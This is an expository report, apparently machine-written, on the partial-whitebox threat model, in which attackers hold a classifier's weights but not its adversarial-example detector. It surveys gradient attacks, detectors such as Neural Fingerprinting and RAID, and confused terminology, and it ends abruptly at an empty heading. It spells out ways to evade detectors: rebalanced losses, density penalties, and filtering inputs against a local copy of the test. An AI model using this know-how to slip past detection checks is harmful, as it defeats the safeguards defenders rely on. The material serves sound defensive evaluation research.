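# The Partial-Whitebox Threat Model: Attackers Who Have the Model Weights but Not the Detection Test

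## Background: manipulated inputs and the tests that look for them

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "truck" or "airplane". An attacker can make even a very accurate classifier assign the wrong label by changing the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Models that filter spam or sort malware have the same weakness. One family of defences leaves the model as it is and adds a detection test, which flags inputs that look manipulated so that the system can reject them. How much protection the test gives depends on what the attacker knows about it. In the partial-whitebox threat model, the attacker has the model's weights but not the test.

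### Classifiers, weights and gradients

A classifier is a function f whose input x is a list of numbers. For a grey-scale image, these are the brightness values of the pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network processes the list in layers. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

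The weights and added constants, together written θ, hold everything the model has learned. Training measures the model's error on labeled examples as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats these steps.

An attacker can run the same calculation but keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to update the input, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The gradient then shows how much brightening each pixel would raise the loss, and one backward pass through the network computes this for all pixels at once. The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights, but not the training data. An attacker without the weights has to estimate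 the gradient from many queries, or attack a different model and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

### Adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given an ordinary input x, a distance measure D and a small limit ε, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model labels x′ wrongly. The limit is meant to keep the true label the same; without it, the attacker could replace a photograph of a truck with one of an airplane. Three common distances are the number of changed pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand.

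A linear classifier for four-pixel images is enough to show the mechanism. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results, and subtracts 0.2 to get a score. It outputs "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original input | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 (A) |
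| Altered input | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 (B) |

In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. An attacker who can read the weights lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. Moving each pixel by only 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, which is twice what the attacker needs. Guessing usually fails, because only two of the 16 ways to shift four pixels up or down by 0.1 push the score below zero.

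Larger inputs make the attacker's job easier because the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels while the limit on each pixel stays the same (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). With 784 pixels and the same average weight size as in the table, changing every pixel by one grey level in 255 would move the score by about 6.1. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the attack on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a limit of 0.25 per pixel. This limit is less generous than it sounds because the images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

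Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how well this linear explanation applies to them. Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's logit rises almost linearly between an ordinary image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two images lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends in the attack direction than in a random one. Both findings can be true, because a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight. The attacks don't depend on the network being close to linear, because an attacker with the weights can recompute the gradient after every step.

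### The standard image sets and attacks

Two image datasets recur throughout this literature. MNIST holds 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels, and is much harder. Results on MNIST can be misleading. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that one detector worked on MNIST because of the border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits and slightly grey in typical adversarial ones. The same method found no difference between real and adversarial images on CIFAR-10.

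Four attacks are standard, and all four use the gradient:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to the input.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, repeats that step at a smaller size and each time clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value.
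- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues, changes only a few pixels, choosing the ones that do most to raise the target label.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the x′ that minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′). The term ℓ shrinks as the target label's logit catches up with the others, and the attacker tunes the constant c to keep the change small. A further setting makes the model more confident in the wrong label, at the price of a larger change.

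They differ greatly in strength. Carlini and Wagner ran them on 1,000 MNIST images, with a randomly chosen target label for each:

| Attack | Distance | Success rate | Average change when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 42% | 0.26 |
| BIM | L∞ | 100% | 0.19 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 100% | 0.16 |
| JSMA | L0 | 100% | 45 or 56 pixels, by version |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 100% | 16 pixels |

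FGSM and JSMA are weak attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM to show how linear networks are, and Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes Goodfellow, stress that it was not meant as a serious measure of robustness. BIM is stronger and nearly identical to projected gradient descent, another widely used attack, which differs mainly in starting from a random point. In their standard form, all four attacks target only the classifier, and their formulas have no term for a detection test.

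### Why defenders turned to detection

The obvious defence against adversarial examples is a model that labels them correctly. According to Carlini and Wagner, no proposed defence had achieved this by 2017, and several groups turned to detecting and rejecting such inputs. This seems easier, because the system doesn't have to work out the true label.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that a statistical test should be able to detect adversarial examples. They reasoned that if these examples followed the same distribution as the training data, the model would classify them correctly. It does not, so the distributions must differ. But a difference between two distributions may show only in large samples, and their test needed batches of about 50 inputs. To judge inputs one at a time, they instead retrained the model with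 an extra output class for adversarial examples. They acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner, later got past this approach.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) showed that there is a limit to how much easier detection can be than classification. He proved that a detector robust to every change up to size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2. The construction takes too much computation to be practical, but it gives a way to check claims about detectors. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. The proof applies to detectors that hold against every possible change within the limit. It does not rule out a test with blind spots that a particular attacker fails to find because they don't know the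 test.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detection test computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold τ. One detector, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, runs the network many times on the same input, switching off randomly chosen units each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the score. The idea is that switching off units often changes the network's answer on an adversarial image but not on an ordinary one. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and set τ to 0.02, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST and flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images.

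Those two percentages are the true positive rate, the share of manipulated inputs that the test flags, and the false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold in a test like this one raises both. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as a single number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

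A test can have a high AUC and still be unusable. Suppose test A scores 95% of manipulated inputs above every ordinary input and the other 5% below them all. Test B scores 95% of ordinary inputs below every manipulated input and the other 5% above them all. Both tests have an AUC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 95% of the manipulated inputs and B catches none, because B's threshold must fall below the scores of that 5% of ordinary inputs before B flags any manipulated ones. On a service that receives a million ordinary images and 100 manipulated ones a day, B could catch all 100 only by also rejecting 50,000 ordinary images, so about one flag in 500 would be correct.

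Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues trained a second network to detect adversarial examples from the classifier's inner layers. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, it detected FGSM and JSMA examples with 99% probability. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. A detector that rejects more than a quarter of legitimate inputs has few uses. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise researchers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be useful or worthless depending on which inputs it gets wrong.

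### Threat models

These rates mean little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker produced the manipulated inputs. A threat model specifies this. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals (e.g. whether any wrong label will do), knowledge (e.g. what the attacker can see of the system) and capabilities (e.g. how far each input may change). They argue that without such assumptions, no experiment can properly contradict a defender's claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates obtained under different threat models are not comparable.

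The basic division of attackers by knowledge is between white-box attackers, who know the model and its parameters completely, and black-box attackers, who know neither but can usually send inputs and observe the outputs. These terms now also apply to attacks on language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists white-box access as a requirement of GCG, a gradient-guided attack on such models, and describes an intermediate "gray-box" attacker, who may know the architecture but not the parameter values.

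These definitions all include knowledge of the model but differ on what else the attacker has. Grosse and colleagues count the architecture, parameters and training data as white-box knowledge. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes complete access to the model's defences. The difference is large for a system with a separate detection test. Under the stricter definition, a full white-box attacker has both the weights and the complete test, including its method, learned parameters, any secret random values and threshold. A black-box attacker has neither. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research tends to treat each kind of knowledge as either present or absent. Even when knowledge is treated this way, an attacker can have the model without the test.

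## What the attacker knows and what stays hidden

*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who has the weights θ and can query the model f and its derivatives without limit, but knows nothing about the data that define the detection test. Those data are a set of secret values called fingerprints, a function D that measures how closely an input matches them (not the distance measure D of the previous section), and the threshold τ. The attacker also doesn't know how many fingerprints there are. In slides for a talk, Zheng (2018) sorts attackers by whether they know θ and whether they know the fingerprint data, and calls those who know only θ "greybox" or "partial-whitebox", two of several names for this setting.

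The definition extends to any detector. If T is the complete detection test, the system returns the label f(x) when T accepts x and rejects the input otherwise. The attacker starts from an ordinary input x with true label y and needs an adversarial example x′ that T accepts. The weights θ are enough to find adversarial examples, but checking whether T accepts one requires T. A partial-whitebox attacker chooses x′ using x, y, θ and perhaps some information about T, but not enough to compute its output.

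The phrase "some information about T" is broad, which causes most of the difficulty in applying the definition. Neural Fingerprinting is a good first example because its secret is easy to identify.

### How Neural Fingerprinting works

The defender trains the model so that adding certain small changes to an input near real data changes the output in a prearranged way. To test a new input, the defender adds the same changes and checks for that response. An adversarial example should fail the test because training enforced the response only near real data.

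The defender first picks N input changes, Δx₁ to Δx_N. Dathathri and colleagues drew each pixel's change uniformly at random between a negative and a positive bound. On MNIST, they used 10 changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, they used 30 changes of up to 0.003 per pixel, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

Next, the defender sets an expected output change Δyᵢⱼ for each input change Δxᵢ and each class j. The output is measured as φ(x), the vector of logits rescaled to length 1. In the main experiments, the expected change was +0.7 for class j and −0.235 for each of the other nine classes. A fingerprint is one pair (Δxᵢ, Δyᵢⱼ), so 30 input changes and ten classes give 300 fingerprints.

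Training then builds these responses into the weights. The defender adds a second term to the usual loss L₀ and minimises L₀ + α · L_fp, where

L_fp = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖φ(x + Δxᵢ) − φ(x) − Δyᵢₖ‖²

and k is the true class of the training image x. The constant α balances the two goals. The term is small when the model's response to every input change is close to the expected one for the true class. The extra goal cost little accuracy: the trained networks labeled about 99.3% of MNIST test images and 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, similar to the same networks without fingerprints.

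At test time, the defender computes the average mismatch for each class j:

Dⱼ(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖φ(x + Δxᵢ) − φ(x) − Δyᵢⱼ‖

The test accepts x if Dⱼ(x) ≤ τ for at least one class, which doesn't have to be the class that the model outputs. All classes share the same input changes, so one check takes N + 1 runs of the model. If the output did not respond to these changes at all, the mismatch for every class would equal the length of the expected output change, about 0.99, and the test would reject x at any threshold well below that. Against standard attacks aimed only at the classifier, the method reached AUCs of about 0.99 or higher.

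Under the general definition, the attacker wants to maximise the model's error on x′ while keeping the mismatch Dⱼ(x′) below τ for some j. A partial-whitebox attacker can compute the error and its gradient, but not the mismatch, because its formula contains values they don't have.

### A case with two fingerprints

Dathathri and colleagues also analyse linear classifiers, where the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The test uses only the label. When the input is changed, the label is expected either to switch or to stay the same, and the model's response must match exactly. Their theorem uses four fingerprints, two for each class. Two are enough to check the inputs that the model labels "B".

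Take the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, with its score of 2p₁ − p₂ + 3p₃ − 2p₄ − 0.2. Suppose that every real B image scores between −1.0 and −0.5. The defender picks two input changes:

- Brighten pixel 1 by 0.25. This raises the score by 0.5, which is too little to lift a real B image above zero, so the label should stay "B".
- Brighten pixel 1 by 0.5. This raises the score by 1.0, which lifts every real B image above zero, so the label should switch to "A".

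One of the inputs below is a real B image with pixels 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. The other is the adversarial example from the previous section, an A image in which the attacker shifted each pixel by 0.1.

| | Score | After first change | After second change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real B image | −0.7 (B) | −0.2 (B) | 0.3 (A) | Accepted |
| Altered A image | −0.4 (B) | 0.1 (A) | 0.6 (A) | Rejected |

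The altered image fails because it lies just across the boundary between the two labels, where no real B image does. An attacker who knew the fingerprints would shift each pixel by 0.12 instead of 0.1, which gives a score of −0.56 and passes both checks. If the limit is 0.1 per pixel, no altered version of this image can pass, since the lowest score within reach is −0.4. An attacker with the weights but not the fingerprints can reach any of these scores just as easily, but cannot know that −0.56 passes while −0.4 and −1.1 do not. They might still land in the accepted range by luck.

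The test also passes any input with a score between −1.0 and −0.5, even one that looks nothing like a real B image. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that, for linear models, a large change parallel to the boundary can escape detection. They suggest also checking an input's distance from the nearest known example, though this could take a lot of computation.

However, the linear case is a poor model of secrecy, because an attacker with the weights and a good sample of real images could work out the best input changes. According to the theorem, these changes point along the weights, and the real images nearest to and farthest from the boundary determine their sizes. The random input changes used for deep networks don't follow from the data in this way, though an attacker might still be able to infer them from the trained weights.

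### The parts of a detection test

A fingerprint test has several parts, and so do other detection tests. A defender may succeed in hiding one part while another is public.

The most basic secret is that the test exists. Carlini and Wagner define a "zero-knowledge" adversary who builds adversarial examples for the undefended model and does not know about the detector. This unaware attacker tries to fool the classifier and stops after succeeding, as the attacker did at −0.4 in the example. But a single visible rejection may reveal that something is checking the inputs.

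An attacker who knows about the test may also know its method. Carlini and Wagner's "limited-knowledge" adversary knows which detection scheme is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This method-aware attacker can build a substitute test by following the same procedure on similar data. The substitute's trained parameters will differ from the real test's because they depend on the training examples and usually on random starting values. Experiments are needed to determine whether this difference protects the defender.

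If the detector is a neural network, the defender uses the training data to set its parameters and no longer needs the data afterward. Other tests compare each new input directly with stored training examples, so the data remain part of the test.

Only some random values in detection tests are secrets. In Neural Fingerprinting, the defender draws the fingerprints once, stores them, and uses them for every input. The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues instead switches off a new random set of units each time it runs. Carlini and Wagner used 30 such runs per input. Not even the defender knows in advance which units will be switched off, so a full white-box attacker doesn't know either. A test that relies only on fresh randomness therefore has no random secret that a full white-box attacker would know and a partial-whitebox attacker would not.

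When the test uses stored values, the attacker may know the distribution they were drawn from without knowing the values. Dathathri and colleagues seem to consider this attacker in parts of their work, although their basic definition gives the attacker no knowledge of the fingerprints. In one variant, they randomly flip the signs of the expected output changes to make them harder to guess. For their grey-box evaluation, they draw every entry of each expected output change uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, so that an attacker can assume as little as possible about the structure. They also evaluate attacks based on expectation over transformation, which optimises an input against the average of many random draws and so requires the attacker to know the distribution.

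The threshold is usually the easiest part to guess. A defender has to avoid rejecting many legitimate inputs, so an attacker who can compute the test's scores can run it on a set of ordinary images and find the threshold that would flag 1% of them, which is probably close to the real one.

Finally, Dathathri and colleagues allow unlimited queries to the model but do not specify whether the attacker can also submit inputs to the test and learn which ones it rejects. An attacker who sees these verdicts can check guesses against the real test. In the four-pixel example, a handful of rejections would be enough to locate the accepted range.

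### A more exact account of partial knowledge

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, offer a way to write such differences down. They represent each thing an attacker knows as an oracle, a function that returns a specified piece of information. For defences, they distinguish three levels:

- Full awareness gives the attacker the method and its exact parameters.
- Partial awareness gives the method and a set of possible parameters that includes the real ones.
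- At the lowest level, the attacker has only a set of possible defences, each with its own possible parameters.

Describing partial awareness as a set of candidate parameters makes it a matter of degree. An attacker who has narrowed the set to two candidates is close to a full white-box attacker, while one with a billion candidates may be little better off than someone who knows only the method. The formal version puts the real parameters at a random position in the set, so it treats all candidates as equally likely. An attacker who knows that some secret values are more likely than others has more information than the formal version assumes.

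The framework also orders pieces of information. In the simplest case, one piece dominates another if an efficient algorithm can compute the second from the first. By this criterion, a part of the detection test is hidden only if the attacker cannot efficiently compute it from what they already have, including θ, so keeping it in a separate file is not enough to hide it.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe an attack as a game in which the defender has a distinguisher, a procedure that tries to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones, and the attacker has their own version of it. The attacker produces candidates until one passes their version, then submits it, and loses if the defender's distinguisher flags it. The two versions are identical by default. When they differ, this report calls the attacker's version a substitute test, and the attack's success depends on how closely the two agree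 on the inputs the attacker produces. The framework doesn't include the distinguisher's verdicts among its types of defence information, but it has an oracle that gives the attacker the model's labels and counts their remaining queries. A similar oracle could represent access to the defender's test.

Attack papers rarely draw these distinctions. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers from 2022 or later on attacks against image classifiers, and none of the attacks used information about a defence.

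The table compares three attackers who all fit the phrase "weights but not the test" with the full white-box attacker.

| What the attacker has | Unaware | Method-aware | Method-aware, knows the distribution | Full white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existence of the test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data of the test | No | Similar data | Similar data | Yes |
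| Trained parameters | No | No | No | Yes |
| Distribution of the secret values | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secret values themselves | No | No | No | Yes |
| Threshold | No | No, but may estimate it | No, but may estimate it | Yes |
| Verdicts | No | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Can compute them |

A detector that stops the unaware attacker may fail against either of the next two. A paper that reports a result for an attacker "without access to the detector" therefore needs to state which of these parts the attacker lacked.

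### Detectors that read the model's inner layers

The definition assumes that the model and the test can be told apart. This is harder with the many detectors that work on the model's internal values. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024), a different work from Neural Fingerprinting, describes two common designs. In one, the defender trains an additional output head on one of the network's layers. In the other, the defender applies a statistical model to the network's activations, the values its units produce for a given input. Both designs leave the main model unchanged.

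An attacker with θ can compute all of these activations, so they know exactly what the detector receives as input, but not how it processes that input. For example, Metzen and colleagues trained a second network as a detector. An attacker who has the classifier's weights but not the second network's still fits the definition. When the classifier and detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner give the attacker only the classifier, because they want to measure how much security the detector adds.

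Whether the detection test stays hidden depends on which weights the attacker obtained. If the defender stores the additional head in the same file as the classifier, an attacker who copies that file also gets the trained test.

### Classifiers with an extra class for adversarial examples

Sometimes the detection test cannot be separated from the model. Grosse and colleagues retrained a network with an extra class for adversarial examples, so the same network both classifies and detects. An attacker who has its weights can run it on an altered image and see whether it outputs that class.

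Gong and colleagues' defence, like Grosse's, is trained on ordinary images and adversarial versions of them, but it uses a separate network that only decides whether an image is adversarial. The defender can publish the classifier and keep this network secret. The partial-whitebox threat model therefore applies to Gong's defence but not to Grosse's, even though the two detect adversarial examples in almost the same way.

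For detectors that cannot be separated from the classifier, Carlini and Wagner withhold the combined network's weights from the limited-knowledge attacker. They compare attacks on this network with attacks on an undefended classifier whose weights are also hidden. This fairly measures what the defence adds, but it tests transfer from one model to another, not a partial-whitebox attacker. An attacker might also hold the ordinary classifier that came before the combined network, which would give them the weights of a related model but not of the one under attack.

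Neural Fingerprinting lies between these two defences. Anyone can run the model without the fingerprints, so the definition applies. But the defender trains the weights to fit the fingerprints, so adding the test changes the model, and the weights depend on the secret. The defender also has to retrain the model to change the fingerprints, but could replace a separate detector at any time.

### A public test with a secret threshold

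The last case is Feinman and colleagues' second detector, which uses kernel density estimation. It fits the wording of the definition but hardly its purpose, because it has no secret random values and relies on features that the classifier already computes. If the model labels an input as a 7, the detector compares the input's values in the model's last hidden layer with those of the training images of 7s. It averages the similarities into a density score and rejects the input if the score is below τ.

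If the defender publishes the method and all its settings except the threshold τ, and the training images come from a public dataset such as MNIST, an attacker with θ can compute the exact score of any input. This attacker is still technically partial-whitebox, because they lack only the threshold and so cannot be sure of the verdict.

Hiding the threshold τ gives almost no protection. Carlini and Wagner attacked this detector by adding a term to their attack's objective that penalises a low density score. The penalty disappears once the altered image scores higher than half of the training images. The attacker doesn't need τ to compute this term, and a defender who set τ high enough to reject such an image would also reject about half of the training images. On MNIST, the altered images evaded the detector. Their average L2 distance from the originals was 3.81, large enough that people begin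 to notice the changes, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network. The density score caused this increase, which would have been the same if τ were public.

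## Names for this setting and the settings it is confused with

Researchers have called an attacker with the weights but not the detection test "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box". These terms come from attacks on a single model, but a system with a detection test has two parts, and an attacker may be able to inspect only one. Some researchers choose the term by what the attacker knows about the model, others by what the attacker knows about the test.

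### One attacker, four labels

Dathathri and colleagues changed their terms several times while revising the Neural Fingerprinting paper. In March 2018, they reported results against "blackbox-attackers", whom they defined as knowing the model but not the fingerprints. They used "whitebox" for attackers who knew both.

In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a talk given in Bengaluru that December, Zheng (2018) used "blackbox" in its usual sense, for an attacker who has neither the weights nor the fingerprints. Zheng now called an attacker who has only the weights "greybox" or "partial-whitebox". Zheng's table omits the remaining case, an attacker who has the fingerprints but not the weights.

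The June 2019 revision mixes the terms "partial-whitebox" and "greybox". Dathathri and colleagues list its Wasserstein attack among the "PW-attacks" (partial-whitebox attacks) when they give the attack's settings, but call it "greybox" when they report the result. The two terms mean the same thing here. However, Dathathri and colleagues also use "grey-box" for the evaluation with randomly drawn output changes, where some attackers have more information because they know the distribution of the fingerprints.

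Another caption in the same revision calls attackers who "know model" but "not fingerprints" "whitebox-attackers". Its table lists ten AUCs for Neural Fingerprinting, five on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. All ten match those given for "blackbox-attackers" in the March 2018 version.

In 2018, the choice of name made little practical difference. The reported AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 when the attacker lacked the fingerprints and 0.988 when an adapted version of the attack used them. By the December talk, Zheng had unpublished attacks that lowered the AUC to 0.70, and to below 0.5 when allowed larger changes. The 2019 revision describes an attack with the fingerprints that lowers the AUC to about 0.5, which is chance, so from then on readers needed to know whether a reported AUC assumed an attacker with the fingerprints.

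In their March 2018 results, Dathathri and colleagues also use "blackbox" and "whitebox" for defences. They compared their method with LID, a detector by Xingjun Ma and colleagues that estimates how many dimensions the data around an input occupy. As a "whitebox" defence, LID had trained on examples of the attack it would face, and its AUC against JSMA on CIFAR-10 was 0.96. As a "blackbox" defence, it had apparently trained only on FGSM examples, and its AUC fell to 0.90. Zheng likewise calls Neural Fingerprinting a "blackbox defense" because it assumes no knowledge of the attacker. Used this way, the terms describe what the defender knows about the attack, whatever kind of attacker the defender faces.

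### The three adversaries of Carlini and Wagner

More precise terms already existed. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three adversaries, following a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues. A zero-knowledge adversary is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection method but not the detector's trained parameters. A perfect-knowledge adversary knows both and can use them to fool the model and the detector together.

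All three names refer to how much the attacker knows about the detector. A zero-knowledge adversary may know everything about the classifier. The term is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.

If the detector is separate from the classifier, the zero-knowledge and limited-knowledge adversaries are both partial-whitebox, and the perfect-knowledge adversary is a full white-box attacker.

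If one network both classifies inputs and detects adversarial ones, as in Grosse and colleagues' defence, none of the three adversaries is partial-whitebox. The zero-knowledge and limited-knowledge adversaries lack the weights of the network they need to fool, while the perfect-knowledge adversary has both its weights and the detection test.

Neural Fingerprinting doesn't quite fit these definitions, because the model has no unsecured version to attack. Still, someone who downloads the fingerprinted model's weights and doesn't suspect a detection test will behave just like a zero-knowledge adversary. "Unaware" describes both cases, because it refers only to what the attacker knows about the test.

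Carlini and Wagner also use the colour terms, and call the limited-knowledge attack "black-box". When the detector is a separate model, however, this adversary has the real classifier and needs a substitute only for the detector. "Black-box" here describes the detector, much as it does in the Neural Fingerprinting paper from a few months later.

According to Carlini and Wagner, the limited-knowledge attack is worth testing only if the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded. If an attack that ignores the detector already gets past it, an attacker who knows the detection method can use the same attack. If an attacker with the complete detector fails, one with less information will fail too.

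The second inference is sound for the best possible attack, but not always for the attack that researchers ran. When Dathathri and colleagues first adapted standard attacks to use the fingerprints, the AUC stayed at 0.95 or higher. They traced this to the optimisation, which had to lower two losses, one for misclassification and one for the fingerprint mismatch. The losses oscillated instead of falling together.

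Their new attack rebalances the two losses as it runs. If Δ is the amount by which the altered image's mismatch exceeds the original's, the attack multiplies the mismatch loss by 10^Δ and the misclassification loss by 0.1^Δ. At Δ = 1, the mismatch counts 100 times as much relative to misclassification as it does at Δ = 0. This attack reduced the AUC to about 0.5, using 50,000 steps and changes of at most 0.031 per pixel. The standard attacks had failed because the optimiser got stuck, so their failure did not show that an attacker needs the fingerprints to succeed.

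### White-box access to the model or to everything

Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, define a white-box attacker only by its knowledge of the neural network. They divide white-box attackers into static adversaries, who are unaware of any detector and use existing attacks, and adaptive adversaries, who know about the detector and its internal parameters. Their static adversary is partial-whitebox in this report's terms.

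Eniser and colleagues' detector, RAID, looks for neurons in the classifier whose average activation differs between ordinary and adversarial images. It picks some of these neurons at random and trains a second, simpler classifier on their activations. An attacker with only the first classifier's weights does not know which neurons the detector monitors or how the second classifier weighs them. The researchers tested RAID against static adversaries using six standard attacks.

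By contrast, *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows the configuration and weights of both the network and the detector. It points out a simple attack in which this attacker runs many adversarial examples on a local copy of the system and sends only those that the copy fails to flag. If the detector catches 99% of the attacker's examples, they need about 100 local attempts on average to find one that passes. A static adversary cannot filter examples this way because they have no copy of the detector, so 99 of every 100 examples they send would be caught.

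The word "adaptive" is also ambiguous. Eniser and colleagues use it for an adversary who has the detector's parameters, and their scheme has no category for one who knows only the method. More commonly, an adaptive attack is any attack designed against the particular defence, which includes attacks by a limited-knowledge adversary who trains a substitute detector. Researchers may also allow an attacker to see the complete test but then run plain FGSM, whose formula doesn't use the test, so the experiment measures an unaware attacker regardless of the stated threat model.

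An extended version, P-RAID, trains a pool of detectors on different sets of neurons and picks one at random for each input. Eniser and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would have to fool every detector in the pool, which could be arbitrarily large and contain different types of classifier. An attacker who has the whole pool is a full white-box attacker, because the detector is chosen anew for each input, as with the randomness in Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. The setting can look like a partial-whitebox one because the attacker doesn't know which detector will run.

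"Grey-box" is also used inconsistently. The "gray-box" attacker in the survey of language-model robustness lacks the parameter values and so cannot compute the model's gradients, whereas Zheng's "greybox" attacker can compute them.

### The names side by side

In the table, "open" means that the definition does not settle the point.

| Name | Used by | Weights | Method of the test | Parameters of the test | Kind of attacker |
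|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | Yes, if the detector is separate | No | No | Unaware |
| Limited-knowledge, "black-box" | Carlini and Wagner | Yes, if the detector is separate | Yes | No | Method-aware |
| Perfect-knowledge, "white-box" | Carlini and Wagner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full white-box |
| Blackbox | Dathathri and colleagues, March 2018 | Yes | Open | No | Partial-whitebox |
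| Greybox, partial-whitebox | Zheng | Yes | Open | No | Partial-whitebox |
| Grey-box, with known distribution | Dathathri and colleagues, June 2019 | Yes | Yes | Only their distribution | Method-aware |
| Whitebox, in one caption | Dathathri and colleagues, June 2019 | Yes | Open | No | Partial-whitebox |
| Static white-box | Eniser and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Unaware |
| Adaptive white-box | Eniser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full white-box |
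| White-box | *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full white-box |
| Gray-box | The language-model survey | No | Open | Open | Not partial-whitebox |

### How the names mislead

Suppose an engineer needs a detector for an app that runs entirely on users' phones, where anyone determined enough can extract both the classifier and the test. In a comparison of detectors, the engineer finds that Neural Fingerprinting has an AUC of 0.989 on CIFAR-10 against "whitebox-attackers". The engineer takes this to mean the method is robust to white-box attacks, including attacks on the detector, and ships the fingerprints with the app.

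The attackers behind that figure did not have the fingerprints. On the phone, attackers would have them, so the relevant AUC is about 0.5, from the rebalanced attack. The engineer would have seen the mismatch from the definition in the original caption, but such definitions are easily lost when someone copies a number into another paper.

The opposite mistake is to assume that "black-box" refers to access to the model. The March 2018 results for Neural Fingerprinting are labeled "blackbox", but they cover the case of a company that publishes its classifier and keeps its detector on a server. Such a company might skip them because the label suggests that attackers lack the weights.

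Carlini and Wagner report breaking every detector they studied in the white-box "(and black-box)" setting. A company that keeps both its classifier and its detector secret could wrongly assume that the black-box result covers its case. For separate detectors, their black-box attack still uses the real classifier. An attacker without the classifier's weights would also need a substitute for it, and the adversarial examples would have to transfer to two unseen models instead of one.

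## When an attacker has the model but not the test

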